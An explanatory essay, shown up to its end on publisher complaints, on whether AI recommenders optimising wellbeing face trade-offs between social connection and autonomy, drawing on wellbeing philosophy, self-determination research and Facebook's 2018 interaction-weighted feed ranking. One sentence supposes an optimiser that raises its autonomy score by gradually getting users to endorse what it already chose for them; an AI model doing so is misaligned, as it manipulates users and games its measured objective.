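# Weighing social connection against personal autonomy when AI systems optimise for wellbeing

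## Why wellbeing is more than one objective

Wellbeing is how well a person's life goes for that person. Some researchers and technology executives want artificial intelligence (AI) systems to promote it directly, so that the software behind a news feed, a video service or a chatbot would choose what to show or say based on what makes users' lives go better. But wellbeing has several facets, including social connection and personal autonomy, and an action that helps one may harm another. Social connection means having, and feeling, close and caring ties with other people. Psychologists call the need for it relatedness. Autonomy means acting from choices and values that one endorses as one's own. It differs from independence, which means not relying on others. Someone who gladly relies on her sister for childcare is autonomous without being independent.

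*Positive AI*, by the design researchers van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2024), describes how social connection and autonomy can conflict on a social media platform. Promoting interaction may help people's relationships but infringe on their freedom to choose their own activities. The paper claims that designers cannot easily tell which facet should take priority, and that the answer can change even for one person, who may enjoy a busy social calendar just after moving to a new city but want less of it once settled. It also claims that no solution is optimal, as in environmental policy, where officials weigh biodiversity against human wellbeing. Finally, it claims that favouring one facet can later harm that same facet, because the facets depend on one another in ways that nobody understands well.

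Van der Maden and colleagues argue from examples and earlier literature rather than from a study of a platform. Their claim about backfiring is a prediction, and it is only as strong as the evidence on how the needs interact. Their claim that no solution is optimal is too broad. When facets conflict, no option is best on every facet, but one could still be best overall if there were a sound way to weigh a gain in connection against a loss of autonomy. Whether such a way exists depends partly on what wellbeing is.

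### Objectives, proxies and engagement

An optimising system is built to maximise a quantity, called its objective. Wellbeing cannot be that quantity because no instrument measures it directly, so builders use proxies, which are measurable stand-ins.

A feed can rank posts by predicted response. For each post, a statistical model trained on past behaviour estimates the chance that a user will like it and the chance that she will comment. The software multiplies each chance by a weight, which sets how much that response counts, then adds the results and puts the post with the highest total first. In an invented example, a like has a weight of 1 and a comment has a weight of 10. A neighbourhood group's quarrel about parking has a 5% chance of a like and a 6% chance of a comment, so it scores 0.05 + 0.60 = 0.65. A friend's note that she is home from hospital has a 30% chance of a like and a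 2% chance of a comment, so it scores 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50 and appears below the quarrel.

The objective here is expected response, with likes and comments as proxies, perhaps for connection, perhaps for satisfaction with the content. Together with clicks and time spent, they make up engagement, the recorded use of a product. The calculation counts a warm exchange and an argument the same way, and it has no term for autonomy. A user's comment adds the same amount to the total whether she is glad she stayed or later wishes she had closed the app.

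Such measures appeal largely because they are convenient. The Gradient's *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing* contrasts time on site, which is easy to count, with a sense of meaning or the quality of a relationship, which are hard to measure from activity within one app. Van der Maden and colleagues add that life satisfaction barely changes from week to week, while recommendation software adjusts much faster, so the software can at best optimise for momentary pleasure. A viewer can enjoy one more episode, for example, and regret it in a meeting the next morning. A better proxy would help, but choosing one requires some idea of what it should represent.

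### Three philosophical accounts

Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into three families. Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham gave more weight to pleasures that were longer or more intense. On this view, friendship and self-direction benefit a person only to the extent that they make her experience more pleasant. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, a device that would give someone whatever experiences she most values, for life. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake, which suggests that something besides experience matters, since a person on the machine might feel befriended but have no friends. Hedonists can reply that people who chase pleasure directly tend to get less of it, so valuing friendship for its own sake may bring more pleasure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of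 Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry, the experience machine does not justify the quick dismissal that hedonism often receives.

Desire theorists say that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Someone who wanted to write a novel and wrongly believes she has written one has not got what she wanted. These theories owe much of their standing to welfare economists, who found pleasure hard to measure and turned to the preferences that people's choices reveal. Click data are attractive for the same reason and have the same weakness. If only present desires count, an angry adolescent who wants to harm himself to spite his mother would be better off doing so. If all the desires of a lifetime are added up instead, people would be better off taking Derek Parfit's imaginary drug, which gives no pleasure but creates a powerful craving every morning that they can always satisfy.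 Desire theorists can avoid this result by giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole, and can account for people who never learned what their alternatives are by counting only the desires they would have if fully informed. Each change takes the theory further from what click data record. On this view, connection and autonomy count when and because people want them.

Objective-list theorists name goods that benefit a person for some reason other than pleasure or the satisfaction of desire. *Monism and Pluralism about Value* (Heathwood, 2015) gives James Griffin's list as accomplishment, autonomy, understanding, enjoyment and deep personal relations, so autonomy and social connection each appear in their own right. Martha Nussbaum's longer list includes affiliation and emotional attachment, as well as practical reason. Critics consider such theories elitist because they prescribe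 goods to people who may neither enjoy nor want them. Peter Railton thought a conception of someone's good would be "intolerably alienated" if that good could fail to engage her in any way. Some list theorists partly accept this objection and hold that the listed goods benefit people only when they also bring pleasure or satisfy a desire.

### The psychologists' lists

Psychologists have their own lists of the components of wellbeing, usually with matching questionnaires. Carol Ryff published scales of psychological wellbeing in 1989. Martin Seligman, a leader of the positive psychology movement, proposed five elements, known as PERMA. Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory includes three basic needs. According to *Why single-item measures of wellbeing are best*, by Helliwell, Layard and colleagues, the recent Composite Flourishing Index covers six domains in 22 countries.

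| List | Items | Connection | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryff's scales | Autonomy, environmental mastery, personal growth, positive relations with others, purpose in life, self-acceptance | Positive relations with others | A scale of its own |
| PERMA | Positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning, accomplishment | Relationships | No item |
| Self-determination theory | Autonomy, competence, relatedness | Relatedness | A basic need |
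| Composite Flourishing Index | Happiness and life satisfaction, health, meaning and purpose, character and virtue, close social relationships, financial and material stability | Close social relationships | No item |

(Seligman's "engagement" means absorption in what one is doing. It has nothing to do with recorded use of a product.)

All four lists include connection, but only two include autonomy. PERMA leaves autonomy out, so a designer who adopts it as the target has settled much of the trade-off before setting any weights. A feature that reduces users' autonomy doesn't lower the score unless it also reduces an element PERMA includes, such as meaning or positive emotion.

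Self-determination theory also makes a bolder claim than the other lists. Deci and Ryan count something as a basic need only if satisfying it is essential to wellbeing and frustrating it does damage, in every culture and whether or not people say they value it. They describe autonomy as a sense of volition, and its frustration as feeling pressured to go in an unwanted direction.

Researchers do not yet agree on a list of the dimensions of wellbeing. In *Our Solution to Managing an Absurd 196 Dimensions of Well-Being*, Kashdan describes a study in which he and his co-authors asked 122 experts from 11 disciplines to vote on the dimensions of positive mental health. *Scientists identify 19 core dimensions of positive mental health* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the resulting 19 dimensions include life satisfaction and social connection. Researchers can use such a vote to standardise what they measure,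 but not to settle whether social connection is good in itself or good because it makes people more satisfied with their lives.

### Many sources or many parts

The remark that wellbeing has many facets can mean two things, which people often confuse. One is that wellbeing has many sources. Friends, health, money and control over one's time all tend to make lives better, and a hedonist can consistently accept this. Heathwood treats it as uncontroversial that many kinds of thing are good because of what they bring about. The other is that wellbeing has more than one irreducible part, meaning that at least two things are good for a person in themselves and nothing more basic explains the value of both. Hedonists deny this because they think pleasure explains the value of everything that is good for a person.

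Philosophers call the two positions monism and pluralism. In *Monism and pluralism*, Lin (2015) distinguishes them by how they explain why things are good for you. A monist thinks the explanation is the same for everything that is basically good for you, and a pluralist thinks it sometimes differs. Someone could therefore list knowledge, friendship and self-direction as basic goods and still be a monist, because they think each is good for perfecting human nature. A hedonist could likewise accept every finding of self-determination theory and treat the three needs as conditions of a pleasant life. Deci and Ryan's followers describe needs as psychological nutrients, which rather suits that reading.

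Pluralists mostly rely on direct judgements about cases. Christopher Rice, whom Heathwood quotes, observes that people judge loving relationships good because the love is mutual, and not merely because those involved have a positive attitude to them. A monist can answer that people easily mistake a reliable means for an end, so if friendship nearly always brings pleasure, it will come to seem good in itself. Heathwood warns that this kind of argument may discredit all evaluative intuitions, presumably including the intuition that pleasure is good. Monists also ask why only Griffin's five goods belong on the list, since any criterion for inclusion looks like the single thing that makes them all good. But a pluralist can ask why the monist's list contains only pleasure, and Heathwood doubts that this question is easier to answer.

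The dispute has practical consequences for someone building an optimiser. Suppose a messaging feature raises users' connection by 2 points and lowers their autonomy by 1. If hedonists are right, both changes matter only through their effect on pleasure, and researchers can try to measure that effect. If a point of connection adds 0.3 to average pleasure and a point of autonomy adds 0.5, the feature adds 0.6 and removes 0.5, for a net gain of 0.1. Real effects will be messier, since the value of more company surely depends on how much one already has. Better data might reverse the result, but on the hedonist view there is still a correct answer for the data to support.

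If pluralists are right, the same calculation counts the feature's effect on pleasure but leaves out any value autonomy has apart from pleasure. A pluralist may still add up an overall score, because different goods can contribute to one total. But somebody has to judge how much weight each good gets, because there is no deeper quantity for the facets to predict and so no survey can reveal the correct weights. Some pluralists think certain goods can't be compared at all. A worthwhile trade may also leave a real loss behind. In Heathwood's example, someone who chooses a large milkshake over a medium one has no reason to regret the choice, but someone who spends the day on the beach may reasonably regret missing a philosophical discussion. He adds that a hedonist can also explain this regret by pointing to how different the two pleasures are.

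Monists and pluralists about wellbeing both have reason to reject an optimiser that maximises connection alone. Monists can object that it pursues one source of wellbeing, possibly at the expense of the rest, while pluralists can object that it ignores most of what wellbeing consists of.

### The case for a single score

The best practical argument for reducing wellbeing to one number comes from economists who want governments to pursue it. Layard and De Neve (2023), in *The Case for Wellbeing*, ask how a policymaker with several goals should choose when policy A does better on one and policy B on another. Someone must pick the weights for an average of the goals, and Layard and De Neve think the weights can only come from a single underlying objective. Their objective is how people feel about their lives, which they measure mainly with the question "Overall, how satisfied are you with your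 life nowadays?", on a scale from 0 to 10. Each respondent applies her own weights to friends, freedom, health and everything else, and reports only the result. Nobody else has to decide how much connection counts relative to autonomy, so a recluse who is content with her life can answer 9.

Helliwell and colleagues, who edit the World Happiness Report, argued in February 2026 that most of what goes into a flourishing index is a cause of wellbeing, not wellbeing itself. The Composite Flourishing Index ranks Indonesia well above Sweden, and they attribute this to the weights its authors assigned rather than to how Indonesians and Swedes evaluate their own lives. They still use connection and autonomy to explain wellbeing. Having someone to count on and feeling free to make major life decisions are two of the six variables the World Happiness Report uses to explain differences between countries.

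This is a strong case for a common yardstick but a weaker one for monism. Coherent choice requires a consistent ranking of the options, which a pluralist can also get by setting weights through judgement or a vote. Layard and De Neve also argue that when people are asked why health or freedom matters, they end up talking about how they feel, and no one can give a further reason why feelings matter. Anyone persuaded by the experience machine thought experiment will reject this argument. Life satisfaction also has problems as a theory of wellbeing. *Life satisfaction theories*, a working paper from the Happier Lives Institute, argues that such theories are really desire theories about one's life as a whole, and that they are implausible.

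The camps disagree less about measurement than their titles suggest. VanderWeele (2020), a defender of multidimensional measures, agreed with Ryff and her co-authors that no single question measures wellbeing adequately, but still preferred one question to none. If a survey had room for four or six questions, he would spread them over several aspects of wellbeing. That seems sensible for surveys, and more so for software. Layard and De Neve cite a study in which people's life-satisfaction answers two weeks apart correlated at only 0.55. Averaging over thousands of respondents smooths out such noise, but a system that adjusts one person's feed has only that person's few answers. Even a builder who accepts life satisfaction as the sole goal will need quicker signals of what contributes to it, and will need to know whether increasing connection tends to reduce autonomy.

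## Whether the needs for connection and autonomy conflict

Psychologists who work with self-determination theory, which counts connection and autonomy among three basic needs, tend to think the two seem to conflict only because people confuse autonomy with independence. Chirkov and Ryan (2001) treat autonomy as acting willingly, which does not require doing without other people. On this view, people can depend on each other and remain fully autonomous, so an AI system could bring them closer without reducing their autonomy.

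### Relying on others by choice

A sixteen-year-old choosing her school subjects may leave the decision to her parents because she trusts their judgement or because she fears an argument. She may instead decide alone, either because she has plans of her own or because her parents refuse to be involved. Whether she endorses the arrangement is therefore a separate question from who decides. *Autonomy in Family Decision Making for Chinese Adolescents* (Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues, 2013) studies this distinction between autonomy as independence and autonomy as self-endorsed functioning. Luciano (2009) places autonomy and relatedness on different dimensions, defining autonomy in terms of agency and relatedness in terms of the distance between people. A person can lack both, like a prisoner in solitary confinement, or have plenty of both, as a happily married couple may.

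The distinction resolves some of the apparent conflicts that worried van der Maden and colleagues. A user who accepts a dinner invitation and is glad she did has given up an evening alone but kept her autonomy. Another user, who goes to the same dinner only to avoid feeling guilty, has lost some autonomy. Software that measured autonomy by counting solitary activities would record the same loss for both.

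Still, definitions can only show that it is possible to have both connection and autonomy. Some people have a lot of both money and leisure, but someone who takes a second job gets more money and less leisure. Connection and autonomy might compete in the same way.

### Evidence that they go together

Most of the evidence suggests that the two needs are compatible. Hodgins, Koestner and Duncan reported in 1996 that autonomy predicted more positive social interactions. Knee and colleagues found in 2005 that it also predicted better responses to conflict in relationships, and more satisfaction afterwards. Downie et al. (2008) had people keep diaries of their social interactions and found that these were more pleasant when people felt autonomous, competent and close to others. A likely reason is that people benefit more from company when everyone wants to be there. Weinstein and Ryan found in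 2010 that when people felt pressured into helping someone, neither they nor the person they helped gained any wellbeing from it.

Downie et al. acknowledge that the universal need for autonomy is more controversial than the needs for competence and relatedness, and a sceptic might say that these findings describe only Western individualists. *Differentiating Autonomy From Individualism and Independence* (2003), by Chirkov and colleagues, tested this directly with 559 people in South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United States. The researchers expected practices to vary across cultures, with some more collectivist than others, but they expected wellbeing in all four countries to depend on how far people followed those practices for their own reasons. The results supported this for both men and women. Participants had also internalised "horizontal" practices, which treat people as equals,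 more fully than "vertical" ones, which rank them, and this suggests that hierarchy strains autonomy more than closeness does.

*Can Self-Determination Theory Explain What Underlies the Productive, Satisfying Learning Experiences* reports that South Korean pupils' most satisfying learning experiences involved autonomy, competence and relatedness, while their least satisfying ones involved low autonomy and low competence. This suggests that autonomy matters in collectivist societies such as South Korea, not only in individualist ones.

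These studies are stronger evidence against the cultural objection than against trade-offs. They rely on self-reports, and someone in a good mood may describe both her friendships and her reasons for acting more favourably. They also mostly compare people or occasions, which can hide a trade-off within a single decision. Families with large houses tend to have good cars, because income pays for both, but a family on a fixed budget must still choose between a bigger house and a better car. Similarly, people from kind families may enjoy both closeness and freedom. But an optimiser acts on a particular user, with limited free evenings and particular relatives, and increasing her connection with others may still reduce her autonomy.

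### When affection has conditions

The needs for connection and autonomy conflict most clearly under what psychologists call conditional regard, in which someone gives affection in return for compliance and withdraws it otherwise. If a father is warm after a good school report and cold after a poor one, his daughter must choose between studying to keep his affection and following her own interests and risk losing it.

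In 2004 Assor, Roth and Deci asked college students how far their mothers and fathers had used conditional regard to encourage schoolwork, sport, helpfulness and control of emotions. Students who reported more of it tended to behave as their parents wished, but they also felt an inner compulsion to do so, had less stable self-esteem and resented their parents more. In a further study, mothers whose own parents had made affection depend on academic success had poorer wellbeing, and their daughters were more likely to report being treated the same way by them. Memory may inflate such findings, since resentful students will probably remember their parents' affection as more conditional than it was. If the findings are right, though, these children gave up autonomy and got a poor connection with their parents in return.

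Defenders of self-determination theory can say that the parent, not human nature, has made connection and autonomy conflict. If a jailer makes prisoners choose between food and water, that doesn't show that hunger and thirst are opposed. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the two needs are inherently opposed. But the child still has to choose, and a system that advises her has to take account of how her father behaves.

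Connection and autonomy can conflict even when no relative is manipulative. A son who moves abroad for work with his parents' blessing will still see less of them. *Deconstructing relationships, complementarities and contradictions* is a small interview study of people who had made an important choice for themselves. All of them thought they had chosen rightly, yet every choice seriously damaged at least one relationship. Two of the choices also strengthened others. Three participants said they had made the choice because people close to them had blocked their autonomy. The study is too small to show how common such damage is, and people may remember painful choices more easily than painless ones. But it does show that an autonomous choice can be worth making and still damage a person's relationships.

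### Standing out, and becoming oneself among others

Marilynn Brewer, a social psychologist, described a different tension in 1991. According to her theory of optimal distinctiveness, people want both to belong to a group and to be distinct, and satisfying either wish strengthens the other, so someone who feels lost in a crowd wants to stand out. People therefore favour groups that are large enough to give them a sense of belonging but small enough to set them apart, such as the supporters of a less popular football club.

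Brewer's two wishes are opposed, but her theory does not show that connection and autonomy conflict, because being distinct is not the same as being autonomous. A monk who wears the same robe as his brothers may endorse every part of his life, while a teenager may dye his hair green because his friends dared him to. The theory may explain why people readily assume that connection and autonomy conflict, if they picture an autonomous person as one who stands apart. The football club also shows how a well-chosen option can serve two opposed wishes at once.

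Some philosophers go further and argue that relationships make autonomy possible. On this view, known as relational autonomy, people form their values through relationships, rather than starting with settled values that others then threaten. Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025), in *The Intercepted Self*, describe a self that takes shape through parents, friends, partners, teachers and colleagues, so that a person's decisions are tied to the relationships that formed her. In their view, these relationships do not oppose individuality but make it possible.

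The modest version of the idea is that relationships help to cause autonomy. A child learns to form and defend opinions because somebody listens, so the right kind of connection can produce more autonomy later, and isolation can stunt it. The more demanding version is that having certain relationships is part of being autonomous. Philosophers often discuss a wife who defers to her husband in everything and says she is happy to. If she means it wholeheartedly, self-determination theorists have reason to count her as autonomous. Some relational theorists would deny that she is, because she has no real standing to disagree.

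Their disagreement exposes a weakness in the objection about confusing autonomy with independence. The objection assumes that autonomy depends on what people endorse, but relationships influence what people endorse. Self-determination theorists can say that a wife who complies out of guilt is not acting autonomously, since guilt is a form of pressure. It is harder for them to say this of a wife whose upbringing has left her with no wish to do anything else. An optimiser would raise the same difficulty if it improved its autonomy score by gradually getting users to approve of whatever it had already chosen for them.

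### The balance hypothesis

If the two needs sometimes compete, a designer has to know whether the balance of satisfaction between them matters. Most researchers have assumed an additive model, in which each need contributes separately to wellbeing. Tay and Diener gave this some support in 2011, when they reported that autonomy, competence and relatedness were each independently associated with wellbeing in data from 123 countries. In a simple additive model, a point gained on one need makes up for a point lost on another.

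Sheldon and Niemiec proposed in 2006 that wellbeing depends on how evenly people's needs are satisfied, as well as how much. Across four studies, people with even need satisfaction reported higher wellbeing than people who had the same total spread unevenly. For example, if two people rate their autonomy, competence and connection from 1 to 7, one might score 5, 5 and 5, and the other 7, 5 and 3. Both total 15, but the balance hypothesis predicts that the first person is better off. Researchers can measure imbalance by adding up the gaps between each pair of scores, which gives 0 for the first person and 8 (2 + 2 + 4) for the second.

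*The sum is larger than its parts* (Kratsiotis, Rivkin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the practical difference between the additive and balance views with an employee called Helen. She works from home on an independent task, with fairly high autonomy, moderate competence and almost no contact with colleagues. On the additive view, another independent task would help her as much as a friendly chat, so long as her need for autonomy was not yet fully satisfied. On the balance view, the chat would help most, and another independent task would make the imbalance worse.

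Later results are mixed. Kratsiotis and colleagues report that Milyavskaya's team found the same pattern among adolescents in 2009, for both positive mood and life satisfaction, and that Tóth-Király's team linked balance to positive mood in 2020. But in 2013 Dysvik, Kuvaas and Gagné found that balance at work had no benefit for intrinsic motivation, the enjoyment of work for its own sake, after accounting for total satisfaction. Kratsiotis and colleagues suspected that one-off surveys miss daily changes, so they followed 85 employees over 10 workdays. Support from managers and colleagues together was associated with more balanced satisfaction, which was associated with better mood at work and more vitality at home. The repeated measurements are an improvement, but the sample is small, and a good mood could make someone rate all three needs generously.

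The gap score also has a statistical problem, which the invented profiles below illustrate. The last column assumes that each need adds the square root of its score to wellbeing, so each extra point helps less than the one before, and balance has no benefit of its own.

| Autonomy, competence, connection | Total | Sum of gaps | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 15 | 0 | 6.71 |
| 7, 5, 3 | 15 | 8 | 6.61 |
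| 3, 5, 7 | 15 | 8 | 6.61 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 9 | 0 | 5.20 |

The even profile still gives higher wellbeing than uneven ones with the same total, but only because an extra point of satisfaction raises wellbeing more where satisfaction is low. A researcher who fits a straight line for each need and then adds the gap score could mistake these diminishing returns for a benefit of balance. To tell them apart, she would have to include curves and interactions between the needs before testing whether the gap score improves the prediction.

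Gap scores are also noisier than the ratings they come from. If two ratings vary equally, each has a reliability of 0.8 (the share of variation that is not measurement error) and they correlate at 0.5, then the difference between them has a reliability of (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A gap score also doesn't show which need is low. A lonely person who is free to make their own choices and a popular person under constant pressure can both score 8, although the first needs more connection and the second needs more autonomy.

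Balance would be a bad thing to maximise by itself, because someone with three scores of 3, as in the bottom row of the table, is perfectly balanced but badly off. Kratsiotis and colleagues consider whether Helen should lose some autonomy for the sake of balance, but recommend raising whichever need is least satisfied instead. That advice also makes sense under diminishing returns, so a designer can follow it without knowing which explanation is correct.

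### Whether each need is necessary

Deci and Ryan (2000) went further than the balance hypothesis, arguing that optimal development requires satisfying all three needs and that "one or two are not enough". If so, connection could never compensate for a serious lack of autonomy. Ordinary regression cannot test this, because it estimates average effects and allows a high value on one need to offset a low value on another.

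Ding and Kuvaas (2025), in *Exploring the Necessary Roles of Basic Psychological Needs at Work*, used necessary condition analysis. They plotted employees' scores for a need, such as autonomy, on the horizontal axis and an outcome, such as vigour, on the vertical axis. If vigour requires autonomy, no employee should have low autonomy and high vigour, so the top left corner of the plot should be empty. The effect size is the empty area divided by the total area where points could fall. Jan Dul, who invented the method, suggests 0.1 as the threshold for practical relevance. Ding and Kuvaas also shuffled the data 10,000 times to see how often chance would leave a corner that empty.

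The data came from a single survey of 550 full-time employees in Germany and a survey of 417 in Britain and the United States, who rated their needs two weeks before the outcomes were measured. The needs included autonomy and relatedness, and all the ratings of them concerned work.

| Outcome | Autonomy, Germany | Autonomy, UK and US | Relatedness, Germany | Relatedness, UK and US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
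| Intrinsic motivation | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Seeing one's work as important | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Vigour at work | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.16 |

The results for vigour and intrinsic motivation are fairly convincing. Hardly anyone with very low autonomy or very low relatedness was full of energy at work. The result for autonomy and life satisfaction is much less certain, because Ding and Kuvaas removed one outlier from each sample. With those two people included, the German figure falls to 0.07, which chance could easily explain, and the British and American figure falls to zero, because one person had both the lowest autonomy in the sample and the highest life satisfaction. The figures for relatedness and life satisfaction also fall with the outliers included, to 0.08 and 0.07, but remain statistically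 significant.

Ding and Kuvaas justify the removals by arguing that a necessary condition in social science may have a few exceptions. That is reasonable if the claim is that people almost never thrive without autonomy, but Deci and Ryan said they could not imagine a case in which someone did. The contented employee may not be an exception, though, since a person with little say at work may have plenty at home.

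The minimum levels were also modest. In the German survey, nobody reached the highest intrinsic motivation with autonomy or relatedness below 3 on a five-point scale, or with competence below 3.5. Ding and Kuvaas infer that other factors can partly compensate for low autonomy or relatedness, though they add that few people at those minimum levels were so highly motivated. They ran no experiment, so they cannot tell whether low autonomy limits motivation or bored employees come to feel they have less say.

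### Can more connection make up for less autonomy?

A gain in connection can probably make up for a loss of autonomy when a person has plenty of autonomy and little connection, but less so as autonomy falls. The messaging feature in the earlier example raises connection by 2 points and lowers autonomy by 1. If both are measured on a seven-point scale, someone who starts with autonomy at 6 and connection at 2 gains connection she lacks and still has plenty of autonomy. For someone who starts with autonomy at 3 and connection at 5, the feature reduces autonomy that is already low. An additive model would rate the feature equally good for both people, but the balance studies and diminishing returns both give reason to recommend it only to the first.

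The answer also depends on what the designer measures. A user with close friends but little say over her time might report a satisfying life, which would suggest that connection had made up for her lack of autonomy, while a measure of her energy or enjoyment might suggest that it had not. None of these studies reduced people's autonomy, increased their connection and recorded the result, so they give a designer no figure for how much connection offsets a given loss of autonomy to use in an objective.

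The way people lose autonomy also matters. Researchers on basic needs distinguish an unsatisfied need from a frustrated one, and several have found that frustration predicts distress beyond what low satisfaction predicts. For autonomy, having few options is a milder loss than feeling pressured. If pressure produces the extra contact, the gain in connection may also be smaller than it looks, since the students Assor, Roth and Deci studied had complied with their parents and resented them for it.

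## What happened when Facebook ranked its feed for social interaction

In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would reorder its News Feed, the personalised list of posts on its main page, to encourage interaction between friends and family. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he wanted to strengthen people's relationships and improve their wellbeing, even if they spent less time on the site. Much of what outsiders know about the results comes from internal documents that a former employee, Frances Haugen, disclosed in 2021.

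### Active and passive use

Zuckerberg's reasoning started from a claimed difference between passive and active use of social media. In a passage of *Hard Questions* that Newport quotes, Facebook researchers Ginsberg and Burke (2017) wrote that people report feeling worse after a lot of passive use, such as reading without interacting. They linked active use, "especially sharing messages, posts and comments with close friends", to better wellbeing. Fortune (2018) reported that Zuckerberg then changed the goal he gave product teams from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions", or MSI.

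Early evidence that passive Facebook use harmed people was stronger than evidence that active use helped them. The University of Michigan's *Passive Facebook use undermines how a person feels* describes two studies. In one, students who used Facebook passively felt worse at the end of the day, while those who used it actively did not. In the other, about 80 undergraduates answered questions by phone five times a day for six days. Passive use, unlike active use, predicted more envy, which in turn predicted lower mood. Active use seems to have done these students no harm, but that doesn't show it did them good.

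Burke's own research had also found narrower benefits than the phrase "active use" suggests. According to Fortune (2017), the benefits, which included less loneliness, depended on one-to-one exchanges rather than status updates. In another study, people who clicked more likes and links reported worse mental health. Clicking "like" is active use of a sort, so the category may combine behaviours with opposite effects, although unhappy people may just click more.

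A 2020 experiment by Allcott and colleagues avoids the problem of sorting behaviours into active and passive use. Its main result, as listed in Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, was that paying people to leave Facebook for four weeks slightly improved their wellbeing. Facebook and Google help to fund Partnership on AI. Either talking to friends on the site did too little good to outweigh everything else people did there, or they could get the same good elsewhere. This doesn't refute the claim about active use, since most of what they gave up may have been passive.

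Even if active use helps, the people in the studies had mostly chosen to write to each other. People may not benefit in the same way when software prompts them to interact more. In Weinstein and Ryan's study, people who were pressured into helping didn't benefit from it.

### How Facebook gave interactions points

Facebook also had a commercial reason to want more interaction. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, report that comments, likes and reshares fell through 2017, and that people had been writing fewer original posts for years. Staff feared that users might eventually leave. WGBH (2018) reported Zuckerberg as saying that time people spend interacting in the feed earns more money than time they spend passively watching video. The amount of interaction could therefore serve as both a proxy for social connection and a sign of a healthy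 business.

Facebook took little more than a month to decide how much each kind of interaction should count. Metz describes the process in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. Staff surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive, and learned that people cared more about who was interacting than how. Staff also studied experiments that gave some posts a few more likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write in response. Unlike the survey, the experiments didn't measure whether people found the feedback meaningful. A comment can lead its recipient to post again because she enjoyed it or because she has to answer an accusation.

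The scale for the first half of 2018 gave 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text, and 30 for a "significant" comment, message or reshare. About five words were enough to make a comment significant. (Metz reports 15 points for a reply to an event invitation, while Hagey and Horwitz report 30.) Staff could then multiply the total by a figure for how close the people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

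Points like these can serve as the weights when a feed ranks posts by predicted response, as in the earlier example of the quarrel about parking. Mosseri (2018), in *News Feed Ranking in Three Minutes Flat*, who ran the News Feed, confirms that Facebook's software used such predictions to score posts. Facebook (2021) adds that the weight of each prediction reflects which actions people describe in surveys as meaningful. The company keeps the full formula secret. If the software used the documented points directly, a simplified version would be:

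score = closeness × sum of (points for each action × predicted probability of that action)

Suppose either of two posts could appear at the top of Maya's feed. One friend has posted a photograph of her new puppy, and another has shared an article accusing the local council of wasting money. The probabilities are invented, and closeness is set at 1 for friends.

| Action | Points | Chance, puppy | Points × chance | Chance, article | Points × chance |
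|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 40% | 0.40 | 10% | 0.10 |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 10% | 0.50 | 12% | 0.60 |
| Reshare without text | 5 | 0% | 0.00 | 4% | 0.20 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 3% | 0.90 | 8% | 2.40 |
| Total | | | 1.80 | | 3.30 |

Maya is four times as likely to like the puppy as the article, but the article ranks first because nearly three quarters of its score comes from the 8% chance that she will write a comment. If she would be arguing with strangers, the multiplier lowers the article's score to 3.30 × 0.3 = 0.99. If she would be arguing with members of a group she belongs to, the score falls to 1.65. The puppy ranks first in both cases. But if she would be arguing with the friend who shared the article, the score isn't lowered and the article stays first, even though quarrels with friends are the most likely to damage her friendships.

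### What Facebook measured

By Facebook's own metric, the change worked for a while. Hagey and Horwitz report that in tests in August 2018 it slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of daily users, while time on the platform declined. According to an internal note from November 2019, cited by Metz, the change increased likes and comments between users, daily use, revenue and time spent looking at the feed during 2018. Both accounts can be right if people spent more time in the feed and less elsewhere on Facebook, but they don't show how much user time the company gave up. Zuckerberg's figure of a 5% fall, or 50 million hours a day, doesn't settle this because it came from a related change to Facebook's video product in the last quarter of 2017, as Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics* explains.

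The gains were also uneven. In April 2018 staff found that reliance on MSI was reducing daily use on Android phones in India, and by the end of September they had chosen 11 countries for a mix of MSI and more video. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI no longer increased the number of visits.

None of these figures measures connection. A feed that favours posts likely to attract comments should produce more comments, whether or not it strengthens friendships. Partnership on AI found no public account of how the change affected wellbeing. One internal memo reported that users found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances, which supports the original idea. But in repeated Facebook surveys in the summer of 2018, many users felt that the quality of their feeds had fallen.

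Facebook did run experiments that came closer to measuring relationships. In *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, Merrill and Oremus (2021) describe how the company showed some people's posts more often to randomly chosen friends, then stopped and checked whether each pair stayed in touch. The article doesn't report the outcome. Contact that continues after the software stops promoting it is a better sign of connection than a comment, though neither friend had asked Facebook to intervene.

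Company researchers found the clearest problems in public posts, especially those about politics and news. A November 2018 analysis found that links to the publisher BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and that the pattern extended well beyond BuzzFeed. Other staff found that misinformation and violent content were disproportionately common among reshares. In 2019 data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on political misinformation, low-quality news and anti-vaccine posts. These findings show which posts benefited from the points, but not that the average user became angrier.

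### What publishers and critics inferred

BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, told Facebook that the new ranking favoured divisive posts and put his staff under pressure to make bad content. He had figures from his own site, but he also had a commercial interest in the ranking, and BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. The party had an interest in blaming Facebook for its own attacks on opponents, but Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Spain, Taiwan and India, and these were consistent with the company's own measurements.

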